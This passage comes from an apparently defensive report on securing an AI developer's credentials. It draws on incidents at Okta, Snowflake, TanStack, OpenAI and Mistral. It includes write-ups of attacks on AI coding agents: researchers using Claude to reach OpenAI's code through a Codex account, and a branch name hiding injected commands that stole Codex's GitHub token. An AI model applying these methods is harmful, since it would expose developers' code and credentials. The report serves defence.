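If all 50 accounts require a security key and accept nothing else, a relay site fails no matter how many people give in. Suppose instead that five of the accounts (another invented number) still accept texted codes. An attacker then has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.98^5) of getting into at least one. The security team can find and fix those five accounts, which is much easier than getting 50 people never to make a mistake. The German trial's researchers advise strengthening containment on the assumption that personalized phishing will eventually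 compromise some accounts, according to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where some of them work.

### What security keys leave open

The most common gap is the fallback method. Many login pages let a user who can't find her key "try another way", and a relay site can steer her to that option by pretending her key has failed. If the account still accepts a code, the attacker can relay it as before. The company therefore has to remove the weaker methods as well as add security keys. Each employee should have two keys, so that losing one doesn't lead to a help desk call, since an attacker could imitate such a call.

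Enrolment is another weak point. If a password and a texted code are enough to register a new key, a thief who relays them once can register their own key and keep using it to sign in. Attackers did something similar when they added extra devices to the 93 Authy accounts. *Passkey-themed social engineering leads to identity and cloud compromise* (Ramakrishnan, Vaghela and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who used passkeys as a pretext, secured lasting access through victims' multi-factor settings and then got into their files and email. A company rolling out passkeys should expect attackers to send its staff messages about them. To add a key, an employee should have to use an existing one or have somebody check her identity in person.

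Some applications don't use single sign-on. A supplier's website may have its own password page, and an application that does use single sign-on may still have its old login page running. Cloudflare put a gateway that required a security key in front of its older applications. A program can't touch a security key, so the company should give service accounts short-lived tokens and block those accounts from login pages meant for people.

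Passkeys don't stop device-code phishing, so device-code login needs its own rule. Restricting it may be awkward for an AI developer, because its engineers work on many remote machines that have no browser. The developer can block device codes by default and exempt the few accounts that need them.

### Rolling it out

The people whose accounts would help a thief most should get security keys first. They include the identity provider's administrators, who can change everyone else's login, and the staff who use or approve access to the weights. The enrolment rule has to be in place before keys go out widely, or an attacker could enrol a key during the rollout.

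| Order | Change | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List every application and every login method it accepts | Invoices and network logs show no application missing from the list |
| 2 | Block device-code login, except for named accounts | An ordinary test account can't complete a device-code login |
| 3 | Require an existing key or an in-person check to enrol a new key | A tester with only a password and a one-time code can't add a key |
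| 4 | Give two keys each to administrators, help-desk staff and people who can open or approve access to weights | Every login by these people in the past month used a key |
| 5 | Remove codes and push prompts from their accounts | A tester who chooses "another way" can't get in |
| 6 | Repeat steps 4 and 5 for all other staff and contractors | Login records show no successful login by a weaker method |
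| 7 | Move remaining applications to single sign-on or put them behind a gateway | A valid password on an application's own login page no longer works |

The share of employees who own a security key is a poor measure of progress, because an employee can own a key while her account still accepts a texted code. The login records and the failed test logins are more reliable measures. Any exception should have a named owner and an end date. The security team should repeat the tests every month, since new applications and contractors will keep creating gaps.

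## Protecting sessions and tokens after sign-in

Cloudflare's security keys stopped phishers in 2022. In October 2023, however, an intruder got into the company's Okta system without logging in, by using a copy of a session token that Okta had issued to a Cloudflare employee after a genuine login.

A security key protects only the login. After that, the application relies on a session token, which is the same kind of token however secure the login was. The company therefore has to protect the tokens themselves by making them expire sooner, tying them to a device, rechecking access during the session, limiting which applications get them, and being able to cancel them all.

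### Okta's support files

When a customer reported a problem, Okta's support staff often asked for a recording of all traffic between the browser and the site. A browser sends its session cookie with each request, so the recording contained a working session token unless someone removed it first.

According to Okta's investigation, an intruder could open files in its support system from September 28 to October 17, 2023. The intruder used a service account whose password an Okta employee had saved in a personal Google account while using Chrome on a company laptop. Okta thought the intruder had most likely broken into that Google account or one of the employee's personal devices. The intruder obtained files from 134 customers, fewer than 1% of the total, and used tokens from those files to take over sessions at five of those customers, including Cloudflare and the security company BeyondTrust.

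BeyondTrust's administrator uploaded a recording on October 2, and within 30 minutes an intruder was using the cookie from it. BeyondTrust let only company-managed devices open Okta's administrator pages, which kept the intruder out of them. But the rule didn't cover Okta's API, so the intruder used the same cookie there to create an account with a name like a service account's. BeyondTrust spotted the account, disabled it and told Okta the same day.

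Okta took another two weeks to find the source. Its investigators searched the logs for access to support cases, but the intruder had opened the files directly, which the system logged as a different type of event. Customers could have protected themselves by deleting the cookies from the recording or logging out of Okta before uploading it.

### How long a stolen token works

If a thief is equally likely to copy a token at any point in its lifetime, half that lifetime is left on average. For example, a thief would have an average of 15 days to use a hypothetical 30-day token, 720 times as long as the half hour left on a one-hour token.

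A thief also loses time between copying a token and using it. For a lifetime L and a delay d shorter than L, the average usable time is

(L − d)² / 2L,

because any token with less than d remaining has expired before the thief gets to it. With a delay of 30 minutes, about the most that BeyondTrust's intruder can have needed, half of the one-hour tokens are already useless and the average usable time is seven and a half minutes. The 30-day token still gives the thief almost 15 days.

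These averages understate how long some stolen tokens stay usable. A relay site copies the token when the real site issues it, so the thief gets its full lifetime. Half an hour is also enough time for a program to copy a code repository, or to create an account that will outlast the token, as the intruder tried to do at BeyondTrust.

A thief who copies only a one-hour access token has half an hour of access on average, but one who also copies the refresh token can keep getting new access tokens, provided they can meet any other check the service makes on the application. If the refresh token lasted a fixed 90 days (another invented lifetime), the thief would have 45 days on average. If every exchange renews the refresh token's full lifetime, the thief can continue until somebody revokes it.

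Some services limit the use of stolen refresh tokens by making each token work only once and issuing a new one with every exchange. If a thief uses the token first, the real application will later present the old copy. This reuse shows that two parties have the token, so the service cancels every token that came from the original login. The OAuth security standard of January 2025 requires either this method or device binding for applications that can't keep a secret, such as programs on a laptop. The theft goes undetected if the real application has gone idle, because it never presents the old copy.

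Shorter sessions take up more of users' time because they have to log in more often. A hypothetical employee who works eight hours a day, 20 days a month, would log in about 160 times a month with one-hour sessions and no refresh token, but only once with a 30-day session. People who log in constantly also stop looking closely at the login page, which helps phishers. An AI developer can reserve the shortest sessions for the identity provider's administrator pages and the systems that grant access to weights, and allow longer ones for chat.

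### Binding a session to one device

A device-bound session requires the browser to keep proving that it's on the machine where the session began. Google has built a system for this into Chrome, called Device Bound Session Credentials. It works like this:

1. After the employee logs in, her browser creates a pair of keys. The private key stays in the laptop's security chip, which can sign data with the key but doesn't release it.
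2. The site stores the public key with her session and issues a cookie that lasts only a short time.
3. When the cookie is about to expire, the browser asks for another, and the site sends a fresh challenge.
4. The chip signs the challenge.
5. The site checks the signature against the stored public key and issues the next cookie.

The cryptography is much like a passkey's, but the browser repeats the proof throughout the session without the employee having to touch anything. Someone who copies the cookie can use it until it expires but can't get the next one. If the cookies had lasted only a few minutes, most of the tokens in Okta's support files would have expired by the time the intruder opened them.

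OAuth tokens can work in a similar way. Under the DPoP ("demonstrating proof of possession") standard, the application signs a small statement for each request, and the service checks that the signature comes from the key tied to the token. A stolen token is then useless without the key, although an intruder who controls the application's server may be able to use both.

When tokens are bound to a key in a laptop's chip, malware can't copy the key but may be able to make the chip sign with it for as long as the malware is running. Binding also does nothing against device-code phishing, because it would tie the tokens to the attacker's machine.

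Binding sessions to a device inconveniences users little where everything supports it: an employee who changes laptops has to log in again. But many applications don't support binding, and an employee with an older machine or a different browser may get an ordinary cookie instead. Refusing ordinary cookies stops those employees from working until they get new equipment, while accepting them leaves sessions that a thief can look for.

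### Rechecking access during the session

An identity provider can check at login that an employee's account is active, that the company manages her laptop, and that she's connecting from an expected place. An ordinary token keeps working even if any of these conditions changes an hour later, but applications that recheck them can reject the token.

Microsoft's version, continuous access evaluation, notifies supporting applications when an administrator disables an account or a user's password changes. The notice can take up to 15 minutes to work. Microsoft considers this safe enough to give these applications tokens that last up to 28 hours instead of about one hour, so employees may see fewer interruptions. The arrangement relies on somebody noticing the theft or the thief triggering a check.

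After its breach, Okta began requiring administrators to log in again whenever their network changed. This would have made the stolen cookies much harder to use from elsewhere, but it's annoying for an administrator who moves between the office, a train and home. A network address is also fairly weak evidence of identity, since a thief may be able to connect through the victim's own network. Such a rule also has to cover every way into the system. BeyondTrust had a good rule about managed devices, but its intruder used an interface where the rule didn't apply.

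### Limiting which applications get tokens

Salesloft sold Drift, a chat tool for company websites. Many customers connected it to their Salesforce accounts, which stored their sales and support records. Each customer approved the connection once, and from then on Drift held an OAuth token that gave it access to that customer's data.

Mandiant found that an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025. The intruder then got into Drift's cloud systems, took customers' tokens and used them from August 8 to August 18 to export data from many Salesforce accounts. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Allowed GitHub Token Compromise* reports that more than 700 organizations were compromised. The intruder didn't need to phish anyone at those organizations, and their employees' security keys didn't stop the theft, because the tokens represented approvals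 that somebody had already given.

Google's threat analysts concluded that the intruder mainly wanted more credentials. The intruder searched the exported records for passwords and cloud keys, which people often paste into support requests. Cloudflare, a victim again, found 104 of its API tokens in the stolen data and replaced them all. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on August 20. A week later Google reported that the intruder had also read email in a few Google Workspace accounts, and told customers to treat every token that Drift held as stolen.

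Okta also used Drift, and the intruder tried Okta's token. The attempt failed because Okta allowed connections to its Salesforce account only from approved network addresses. This restriction has the best evidence of any measure a customer could have taken beforehand, since it stopped the same intruder with the same kind of token.

Many companies let any employee connect any application to her work account. An attacker can exploit this by offering a harmful application that looks useful. The employee approves it on the genuine site, and the attacker gets a token for her account without seeing her password. An AI developer should block new applications by default and have an administrator approve each one with only the permissions it needs. It should also remove unused connections.

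Requiring approval makes employees wait. If approval takes weeks, engineers may create personal access tokens and paste them into the tool, which is worse. Approval alone also wouldn't have kept Drift out, because it was an ordinary business product from a known supplier. A narrower scope would have limited what the intruder could export, and the list of network addresses would have stopped the export entirely, though the list would have needed updating whenever the supplier moved its servers.

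### Cancelling tokens from one place

A company needs to be able to cancel every token that an employee or application holds. Application sessions, OAuth tokens and personal access tokens can all keep working after the company disables the employee's account at the identity provider. To revoke them centrally, it needs a list of every place that issues tokens and a way to cancel them in each.

After the Okta breach, Cloudflare replaced many credentials that the intruder could have taken, but it missed one access token and the credentials of three service accounts because it wrongly believed they were unused. In November 2023, an intruder who Cloudflare thought was probably working for a state used them to get into its internal wiki, bug tracker and source code system. The intruder viewed 120 code repositories, and Cloudflare assumed that the intruder had taken copies of 76 of them. Cloudflare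 then replaced more than 5,000 credentials.

Revoking sessions and tokens usually just makes employees sign in again. It disrupts programs more, because an integration or automated job may fail until someone reconnects it. An AI developer that has never tried a mass revocation may hesitate to start one during a real theft for fear of stopping a training run, so it should find out in advance which jobs would fail.

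### From OpenAI's help forum to its code

In July 2026, three researchers at the security start-up Hacktron showed how far into OpenAI an attacker could get with a poorly restricted token. They used Anthropic's Claude to help write their attack. *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026) describes the work as ethical hacking. OpenAI later paid Hacktron $6,500 for reporting OpenAI's part of the problem.

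The researchers began with OpenAI's public help forum, which ran on third-party software, Discourse. On July 25, they took control of the forum's server through a flaw in how it processed uploaded images. The break-in was serious because people signed in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts, and a misconfiguration in OpenAI's single sign-on let the researchers use the forum to take over the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of those who had logged in. According to Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, the victims didn't have to do anything further.

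Some of those people worked for OpenAI. Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026) quotes Hacktron as saying it had compromised "multiple OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts". One employee had connected Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to the company's GitHub organization. The researchers used that Codex account to open a harmless pull request (a proposed code change) in an internal repository. It took them less than 72 hours to get from a bug in a help forum to OpenAI's code.

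The repository held "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets", according to Wall Street Journal sources cited in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026). It did not contain model weights, according to people familiar with OpenAI's systems cited by the Chinese business outlet Yicai in *三人团队、一个Claude，攻破OpenAI内部代码库* (吕, 2026).

Accounts differ on whether the researchers read any code. Plumb writes that they did not, and that they didn't test how much further they could go, although they believed connected accounts could also have given them access to Slack and email. 吕 reports that OpenAI's own review found limited reading of private code and repository information, but no wholesale copying. Both accounts may be right, since Codex may have had to load some files to prepare the pull request.

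OpenAI confirmed its fix about 14 hours after Hacktron's first report. The company narrowed what the forum's login tokens could do and revoked the affected tokens and sessions. The repair was quick, but OpenAI had a report from the people who broke in, which it would not get from a thief.

Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn't Hack OpenAI. OpenAI's OpSec Did*, argues that the sign-on design was the decisive failure, because an intruder who took over any other service on the same login path could have done the same. This seems right, since new flaws in forum software will keep appearing and the company has to assume that an outside-facing server will be compromised at some point. Trent wants separate identities for community sites and production accounts, which would mean a second login for everyone who uses both. Tokens that work only at the forum would provide much of the same protection without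 the second login. Each token can include the name of the service it is for, so that other services can reject it.

Device binding might also have helped, if OpenAI had tied employees' ChatGPT and Codex sessions to their laptops and refused any session without the right key.

OpenAI then carried out a wider security review. According to 吕, its president, Greg Brockman, said the company had at one point moved about a quarter of its production engineers to defensive work, and that they had found and fixed some serious problems. On November 6 OpenAI announced that it would work with Hacktron to test its connections to outside services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026).

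### Tokens held by coding assistants

The employee's Codex account was useful to Hacktron because the employee had already given Codex access to the code. A coding assistant needs to read a repository and often to change it, and it may keep that access for months. It also reads text written by other people, some of whom may be hostile, and runs programs in an environment where a credential is accessible.

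In March 2026, BeyondTrust published an example of how a token could be stolen from Codex. When a developer gives Codex a task, Codex sets up a container, an isolated environment for running programs. It copies the repository there and signs in to GitHub with a short-lived OAuth token, as Hwang explained on the Korean technology site Digital Today. BeyondTrust's researchers found that Codex didn't properly check the name of the branch, the version of the code it was working on. Someone who created a branch with a harmful name could run commands in the container and steal the token.

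The researchers hid the commands with characters that look like ordinary spaces, so a developer might see nothing odd in the branch name. If the harmful branch was the repository's default, a developer could become a victim as soon as she used Codex on it, according to ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Could Allow GitHub Token Theft* (2026).

The token's short life gave limited protection, because a program can use a stolen token as soon as it arrives, while a person working by hand may well be too slow. SecurityWeek reports that BeyondTrust automated the attack well enough to compromise several people who used the same repository.

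BeyondTrust reported the flaw on December 16, 2025. OpenAI rated it critical, released a first fix within a week and added further protections by late January 2026. The changes included stricter input checks and tighter controls on tokens, according to TechRadar's *Not just development tools*. This attack no longer works, but any assistant that handles strangers' text while it has access to a live token could have a similar flaw.

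Erik Avakian, a former state government security chief quoted by Plumb, advises companies to start with the assistant's credential instead of the assistant. For each credential, the security team should find out whose identity it uses, which repositories it can read and which it can change, and whether it can alter automated build jobs or access stored secrets. Avakian recommends giving assistants their own accounts, with short-lived credentials and the narrowest permissions that work, so that an assistant doesn't inherit all of its user's access.

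GitHub can limit an app to selected repositories and give it installation tokens that expire after an hour. But these permissions apply to whole repositories. Many companies keep most of their code in one very large repository, called a monorepo, and GitHub can't let an assistant read some of its folders but not others. A company can require a second person to review changes before they enter the main code. This would prevent an intruder from merging a harmful pull request alone, but the intruder could still read everything in the repository.

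An AI developer that wants to keep its training methods from an assistant, or from anyone who steals the assistant's token, therefore has to put the code for those methods in a separate repository. Its engineers will find this inconvenient, since an assistant is most useful when it can follow a change through all the affected code.

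## Keeping credential-stealing malware off the devices staff use

An infostealer is malware that copies saved passwords, session tokens and keys from a device and sends them to the malware's operator. An infostealer running under an employee's account can usually read all of these.

Most infections are unrelated to the victim's employer. The malware tends to arrive with pirated software, a game modification or a fake installer. Okta found one victim who had downloaded a doctored copy of the strategy game Hearts of Iron IV, and the stolen files included ChatGPT session data. Other lures target programmers. When Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its coding assistant, criminals put fake copies on GitHub within 24 hours. People who downloaded them got an infostealer, according to the security company Trend Micro.

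### How criminals sell the loot

The makers of an infostealer often rent it to other criminals, who collect a folder of everything the malware copied from each infected machine, called a "log". They sell logs in bulk on forums and Telegram channels, and buyers use software to search them for accounts at a particular company or service. Someone can therefore infect a gaming computer without knowing that its owner works for an AI developer, and a buyer can discover that later.

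Sellers also give away some logs to attract subscribers. Okta analysed a free batch released on August 2, 2026, with data from 5,871 machines in 162 countries.

| Service | Login tokens in the batch | Not yet expired on August 2 | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 9,829 | 9,213 (94%) | 4,144 |
| Microsoft | 2,491 | 1,763 (71%) | 1,753 |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 (29%) | 404 |
| Amazon | 349 | 254 (73%) | 245 |

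Okta separately counted 2,937 encrypted tokens, mostly OpenAI's. The batch also contained 24 working API keys for AI services. The gap between Google and Anthropic probably comes largely from how long each service lets a login last.

Okta sells a product that detects stolen sessions, so it benefits if these numbers alarm people. Its conclusion that most of the machines held "AI-related session tokens" relies on counting Google logins, which give access to Gmail and Google's other services as well as its AI. Only 7% of the machines held Anthropic tokens. An unexpired token may also fail because the user has logged out. A single free batch of logs isn't enough to estimate how many infections there are worldwide, or how good the logs that sellers charge for are. Okta saw no stolen sessions for its own single sign-on service in the batch, which suggests that the machines were mostly home computers.

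### Work passwords on home computers

A home computer can still expose a work account. Suppose an employee signs in to her personal Google account in Chrome on her work laptop and lets the browser save a work password. Chrome's sync feature then copies the password to every other device where she uses that account, including the family computer. If one of her children installs an infected game there, the malware steals the work password, and the company's security software doesn't detect the theft because the work laptop is clean. Okta suspected a similar route behind its 2023 breach.

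An attacker can also deliberately target an employee's home computer. In 2022, an intruder who had already stolen source code from the password manager LastPass broke into a senior engineer's personal computer. The intruder recorded the engineer's keystrokes and used them to open an internal vault that held more keys. An AI developer should expect capable attackers to try this on the few people who can open the checkpoint storage.

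### The Snowflake thefts

Contractors often use their own laptops and have logins at several clients. Their machines were a major source of the stolen passwords used in a 2024 campaign against customers of Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses other companies' data in the cloud. The thieves signed in to customers' accounts, exported the data and demanded money.

The Stack reported that Mandiant and Snowflake contacted 165 victims. One of the thieves admitted stealing the call and text records of more than 100 million AT&T customers (Krebs, 2026, *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty in Snowflake Extortions*). A former American soldier was sentenced to 70 months for his role in the thefts (Markovic, 2026, *Ex-US soldier gets 70 months for role in AT&T, Snowflake data thefts*).

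Mandiant found that at least 79.7% of the accounts the thieves used had "prior credential exposure". Infostealers had taken most of the credentials from machines that Snowflake didn't own, according to TechTarget. The oldest password had been exposed in November 2020, almost three and a half years before the first attacks Mandiant saw, in April 2024, but it still worked. Some of the infected machines belonged to contractors who also used them for gaming and pirated software.

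The accounts had no multi-factor authentication, so a password was enough to log in. They also had no list of approved network addresses, SecurityWeek reported. The investigators blamed the customers' stolen credentials and found no evidence of a breach of Snowflake itself. Snowflake has since begun enforcing multi-factor authentication.

The 79.7% figure covers only accounts that the thieves got into, so it doesn't measure how often an exposed password leads to a break-in. Mandiant found hundreds of exposed Snowflake credentials dating back to 2020, and some may have been useless because somebody had changed the password or added a second factor. The figure does show that the victims could have found most of the passwords the thieves used before the break-ins. Requiring security keys wouldn't fully protect an AI developer, because the same malware also copies session tokens.

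### Poisoned software packages

Programmers download packages of ready-made code from public registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. When someone installs or uses a package, it can run commands with the same access to files as that person. If an attacker gets an infostealer into a popular package, programmers who download the new version run the malware.

A criminal group called TeamPCP did this repeatedly in 2026. Its worm, Mini Shai-Hulud, searches more than 100 places where a machine may keep credentials, according to *OpenAI hit by supply chain attack linked to malicious TanStack packages* (Paganini, 2026). If it finds the credentials of someone who maintains other packages, it uses them to publish poisoned versions of those too. Australian police estimate that the group's attacks enabled the theft of more than 500,000 credentials, according to iTnews' *Two Aussies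 alleged to be "principal participants" of TeamPCP hacking group*.

On May 11, 2026, the group attacked TanStack, a free set of tools for building websites. The group published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* reported that the wider campaign compromised more than 170 packages that day. The attackers had hijacked TanStack's automated publishing process, so the malicious versions came from the project's real release system and carried valid proof of origin.

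### Two laptops at OpenAI

OpenAI had already had a warning on March 31, when the automated process that signs its Mac applications downloaded a malicious version of Axios, another widely used package. That process had access to a signing certificate, which shows users' computers that an application comes from OpenAI. OpenAI concluded in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) that the malware probably hadn't taken the certificate, but replaced the certificate anyway. The company blamed its own settings, which didn't tie the process to one exact version of a component and let it accept new packages without a waiting period.

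OpenAI then began rolling out better settings in phases, but it had not finished when the TanStack attack happened. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), published two days after the attack, reports that the malware ran on two employees' devices in the corporate network. OpenAI saw unauthorized access and attempts to steal credentials in "a limited subset" of the internal code repositories that those two employees could read. It confirmed that the attackers took a limited amount of credential material from them, and no other information or code.

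The repositories also held signing certificates for OpenAI's iPhone, Mac, Windows and Android applications. A thief could use one to make a fake ChatGPT application look genuine. OpenAI replaced the certificates and re-signed its applications. It gave Mac users until June 12 to update, because cancelling the old certificate at once might have blocked people from installing genuine copies or opening them for the first time. Meanwhile, it worked with Apple and others to stop anyone getting new software approved under the old certificates.

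OpenAI also isolated the affected devices and replaced every credential in the affected repositories. It brought in an outside forensics firm and found no misuse of the stolen credentials, nor any evidence that the attackers had reached user data, production systems or intellectual property. The two devices didn't yet have the new settings, which OpenAI said would have prevented the download.

This was a real theft of credentials from an AI developer, though nothing OpenAI has reported suggests that the thief came close to the model weights. OpenAI didn't say what the stolen credentials gave access to, and it saw no sign that anyone had tried to use them, so the incident is poor evidence of how far a determined attacker could have got with them.

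The same campaign ran malicious code on the build machines of Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, on May 11. The company replaced the credentials it believed were exposed, but Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) admits, "We missed one." Less than three days later, an intruder was using that credential to copy all of the company's repositories. A ransom demand followed, which Grafana refused to pay. Its investigation, which Mandiant checked, found no access to customers' production systems.

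In the same month, attackers stole about 3,800 internal repositories from GitHub after one employee installed a malicious code editor extension, according to ThaiCERT's *GitHub Confirms Data Breach Caused by Malicious VS Code Extension* (2026). TeamPCP claimed responsibility for that theft too.

### What Mistral has confirmed

The TanStack campaign also hit the French AI developer Mistral. Mistral (2026) traced its part of the incident to one developer's device. The worm published poisoned versions of the software kits that customers use to connect to Mistral's models, and these versions stayed online for roughly three hours. The npm versions didn't work because a file was missing, but the PyPI version could steal credentials from customers' Linux machines. The thieves have claimed far more than Mistral has admitted. The company found "no impact on Mistral global infrastructure" and closed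 its investigation on May 14.

Mistral went further than the advisory in a statement to the press, confirming that the attackers had compromised a codebase management system. The company said the affected data wasn't part of its core code repositories and that its hosted services, user data, and research and testing environments were untouched.

TeamPCP claimed to have about 450 repositories (five gigabytes) of code for training, fine-tuning and running models. It asked for $25,000 and threatened to release everything for free if nobody bought it within a week, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. The advertisement, as reported, offered source code and didn't mention model weights. When Hackread covered the sale in *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack*, no public evidence had confirmed that the files were real.

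Another offer of Mistral code appeared on a forum on September 17. Mistral denied any intrusion, according to Numerama's *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source* (2026). The code on sale closely resembled the May leak, according to TechRadar's *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (2026), so the seller may have been offering old material again. The confirmed facts are one infected device, poisoned customer software and a compromised code system. The thieves and Mistral give conflicting accounts of how much code was stolen and how sensitive it was, and neither account has been confirmed.

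### Stolen Claude sessions

Around the end of August 2026, Anthropic warned some users that a criminal was using common infostealers to copy their Claude login sessions. Malwarebytes' *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users’ expense* (2026) reproduces the warning, in which Anthropic says the criminal used the sessions to "consume their usage". Anthropic signed the affected users out, removed their saved payment cards and refunded charges it identified as unauthorized. One victim admitted downloading a pirated game containing an infostealer, according to Search Engine Journal.

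Criminals pool stolen access of this kind and resell it well below the normal price, according to Engadget's *Anthropic automatically signs out Claude users to protect them from hackers*. Okta cites an AI testing organization that lost $600,000 in credits through one stolen API key.

Someone who hijacks a Claude account gets only a customer's access, though a headline about it may sound like a breach of Anthropic. The thief can send prompts, read saved conversations and perhaps buy more usage but, like someone with a stolen API key, can't download the weights.

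A stolen AI assistant account is more concerning if it belongs to an employee of an AI developer. Her conversations may contain unreleased code or a password she pasted in while fixing a problem. If she has connected the assistant to the company's repositories, a stolen session may also give the thief access to them, as the Hacktron researchers showed at OpenAI.

### Which defences to put in place first

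**Staff should work only on managed devices.** The company should own or control every device that can sign in, restrict what people install on it, and have the identity provider refuse all others. Contractors need company laptops too. This rule would have stopped the Snowflake thieves, who had passwords but no approved device. It wouldn't have stopped the TanStack malware, which ran on corporate devices at OpenAI. It is also expensive for a company with many short-term contractors, who may get a restricted remote desktop instead. Malware on a contractor's home computer can still record what they type and see in that remote desktop.

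**Keeping work passwords out of personal browsers.** Administrators can block personal accounts in the work browser, turn off its password saving and provide a company password manager. This would have blocked the most likely route into Okta in 2023. A ban on saving passwords wouldn't have helped the LastPass engineer, because the attacker recorded the password as the engineer typed it. Passkeys that can't leave the work laptop are better still because staff have no password to save or type.

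**Delaying new packages.** A package manager, the program that downloads packages, can be set to refuse any version published less than a few days ago. heise's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* reports that an outside researcher spotted the malicious TanStack versions after 20 minutes. Mistral's poisoned kits were available for about three hours, so even a one-day wait would have kept out both. This setting would probably have protected OpenAI's two devices. OpenAI was also adding checks on where packages come from, but the TanStack versions had valid proof of origin and might have passed.

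Waiting to install a new version can delay the fix for a security flaw that attackers are already exploiting, so the company needs a quick way to approve urgent fixes. Waiting only helps if somebody else finds the malware in that time, so it offers little protection against a package that does nothing malicious for a month.

Engineers can isolate their development work by installing and running packages in a container or on a remote machine that can't reach the browser tokens or keys on their laptops. Each environment should get only the repository it needs and a short-lived credential. At OpenAI, this would have limited the malware to the repositories in use, though it could still have taken any secrets inside them.

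Build machines need the same treatment. The malicious code that hit Grafana ran on build machines and exposed a credential with far too much access. Grafana has since started issuing short-lived, narrowly limited credentials for each repository. An editor extension may run on the laptop itself, outside any container, so the company should keep a list of approved extensions, which might have protected GitHub's repositories.

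**Companies can hold important keys in hardware.** Application-signing keys can be kept in a dedicated device that, like a laptop's security chip, doesn't release them. If OpenAI had done this, the malware would have found no usable signing key in the repositories, and the company might have avoided re-signing everything. Hardware helps less when malware gets into the signing process itself, as in the Axios case, because the malware may be able to get its own software signed while it is there.

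Some security companies collect logs of stolen credentials and alert customers when an employee's login appears in one. Such a service could have let Snowflake's customers replace many of the exposed passwords months or years before anybody used them. It is much less useful for a fresh session token, which a thief can use within minutes, or for credentials that a careful group never offers for sale. The companies selling the service benefit from making the market for stolen credentials look large, so a buyer should ask how many of its own employees' working credentials a trial search finds.

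Defenders occasionally gain access to the credentials that attackers have stolen. In March 2026 a Mandiant analyst infiltrated TeamPCP and got into the server where the group kept its stolen credentials, according to *Mistral AI et la Commission européenne parmi les victimes de TeamPCP* (2026). Google alerted Amazon, Microsoft and other providers so that they could cancel the credentials, and then sent several hundred notices to victims. Meanwhile, the group had been sharing the credentials with other criminals, including ShinyHunters, in return for part of the ransoms.

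When an alert arrives, the company should clean or replace the infected device before the employee signs in again. As Engadget points out, if the infostealer is still on the device, the next login gives the thief a new token.

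## Verifying callers who ask for an account reset

An employee who loses both of her security keys can no longer prove who she is when she signs in, so she has to persuade somebody at the help desk to reset her password and let her enrol a new device. An intruder who persuades the same person can sign in to the identity provider as the employee and use single sign-on to open every application she may use.

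Account recovery can undo the protections at login. A security key defeats fake login pages, but a help-desk agent can remove the key from the account. Restricting sign-in to managed devices would still help, unless the agent can also approve a new laptop.

### Scattered Spider

The criminals best known for these calls are Scattered Spider, a loose group of mostly young English speakers who also work with other gangs. FBI and CISA's *Scattered Spider* (2023), a joint advisory with Canadian, Australian and British agencies, lists half a dozen other names for the group. One of them, Oktapus, comes from the 2022 text messages that fooled employees at Twilio and Cloudflare.

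Courts have convicted several members of Scattered Spider. Tyler Buchanan, a 24-year-old Scot, was sentenced to six years in prison on November 17, 2026, according to the US Department of Justice's *British National Sentenced to 6 Years in Federal Prison for Hacking* (2026). His four co-defendants got between two and ten years, according to InternetUA's *У США хакера засудили до шести років ув’язнення за крадіжку криптовалют* (2026). In Britain, Thalha Jubair and Owen Flowers admitted taking part in the August 2024 attack on Transport for London, which Flowers joined at 16 or 17. American prosecutors also accuse Jubair and others of 120 intrusions that brought in at least $115 million in ransoms, according to Krebs's *Scattered Spider Hackers Plead Guilty on Day 1 of Trial* (2026). Jubair and Flowers received prison sentences in July, according to Fadilpašić's *Teenage TfL hackers sentenced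 to years in prison following Scattered Spider attacks* (2026).

The arrests haven't stopped the calls, partly because the membership keeps changing. In August 2025, people using the names of Scattered Spider, ShinyHunters and Lapsus$ opened a joint Telegram channel called Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters. Google tracks the recent callers as three separate clusters, partly because their partnerships change and some may be impersonating others, according to a Google report that SecureLogix republished. A help desk has little use for these distinctions because it has to check every caller the same way.

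### How the calls work

The FBI and CISA updated their advisory in July 2025 to describe how a group of attackers uses a series of calls to get an account reset. The attackers first call to learn what the help desk asks before it resets a password. They then call both employees and the help desk to collect the answers for one chosen person. After that, they ask the help desk for a new password, a transfer of the second factor to another device, or both. They also gather personal details from social media and leaked databases, so asking for an employee number or a manager's name stops only callers who haven't prepared.

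Once inside, the intruders register their own device so they can return. They look for documents that contain credentials, instructions for remote access, backups, code repositories and code-signing certificates. In some earlier intrusions, they connected their own identity provider to the victim's single sign-on, which let them sign in as any employee, even after the company changed the passwords. The FBI and CISA haven't seen that method recently.

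The intruders also read the company's chat and email to find out whether anyone has noticed them, and they often join conference calls about the intrusion.

The advisory recommends phishing-resistant authentication and training staff to recognize fraudulent calls, but its list of measures doesn't include a procedure for verifying help desk callers. For that, it links to advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). According to the copy published by Business Wales, the NCSC tells companies to review how the help desk authenticates staff, especially those with elevated privileges.

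### MGM Resorts, Clorox and Marks and Spencer

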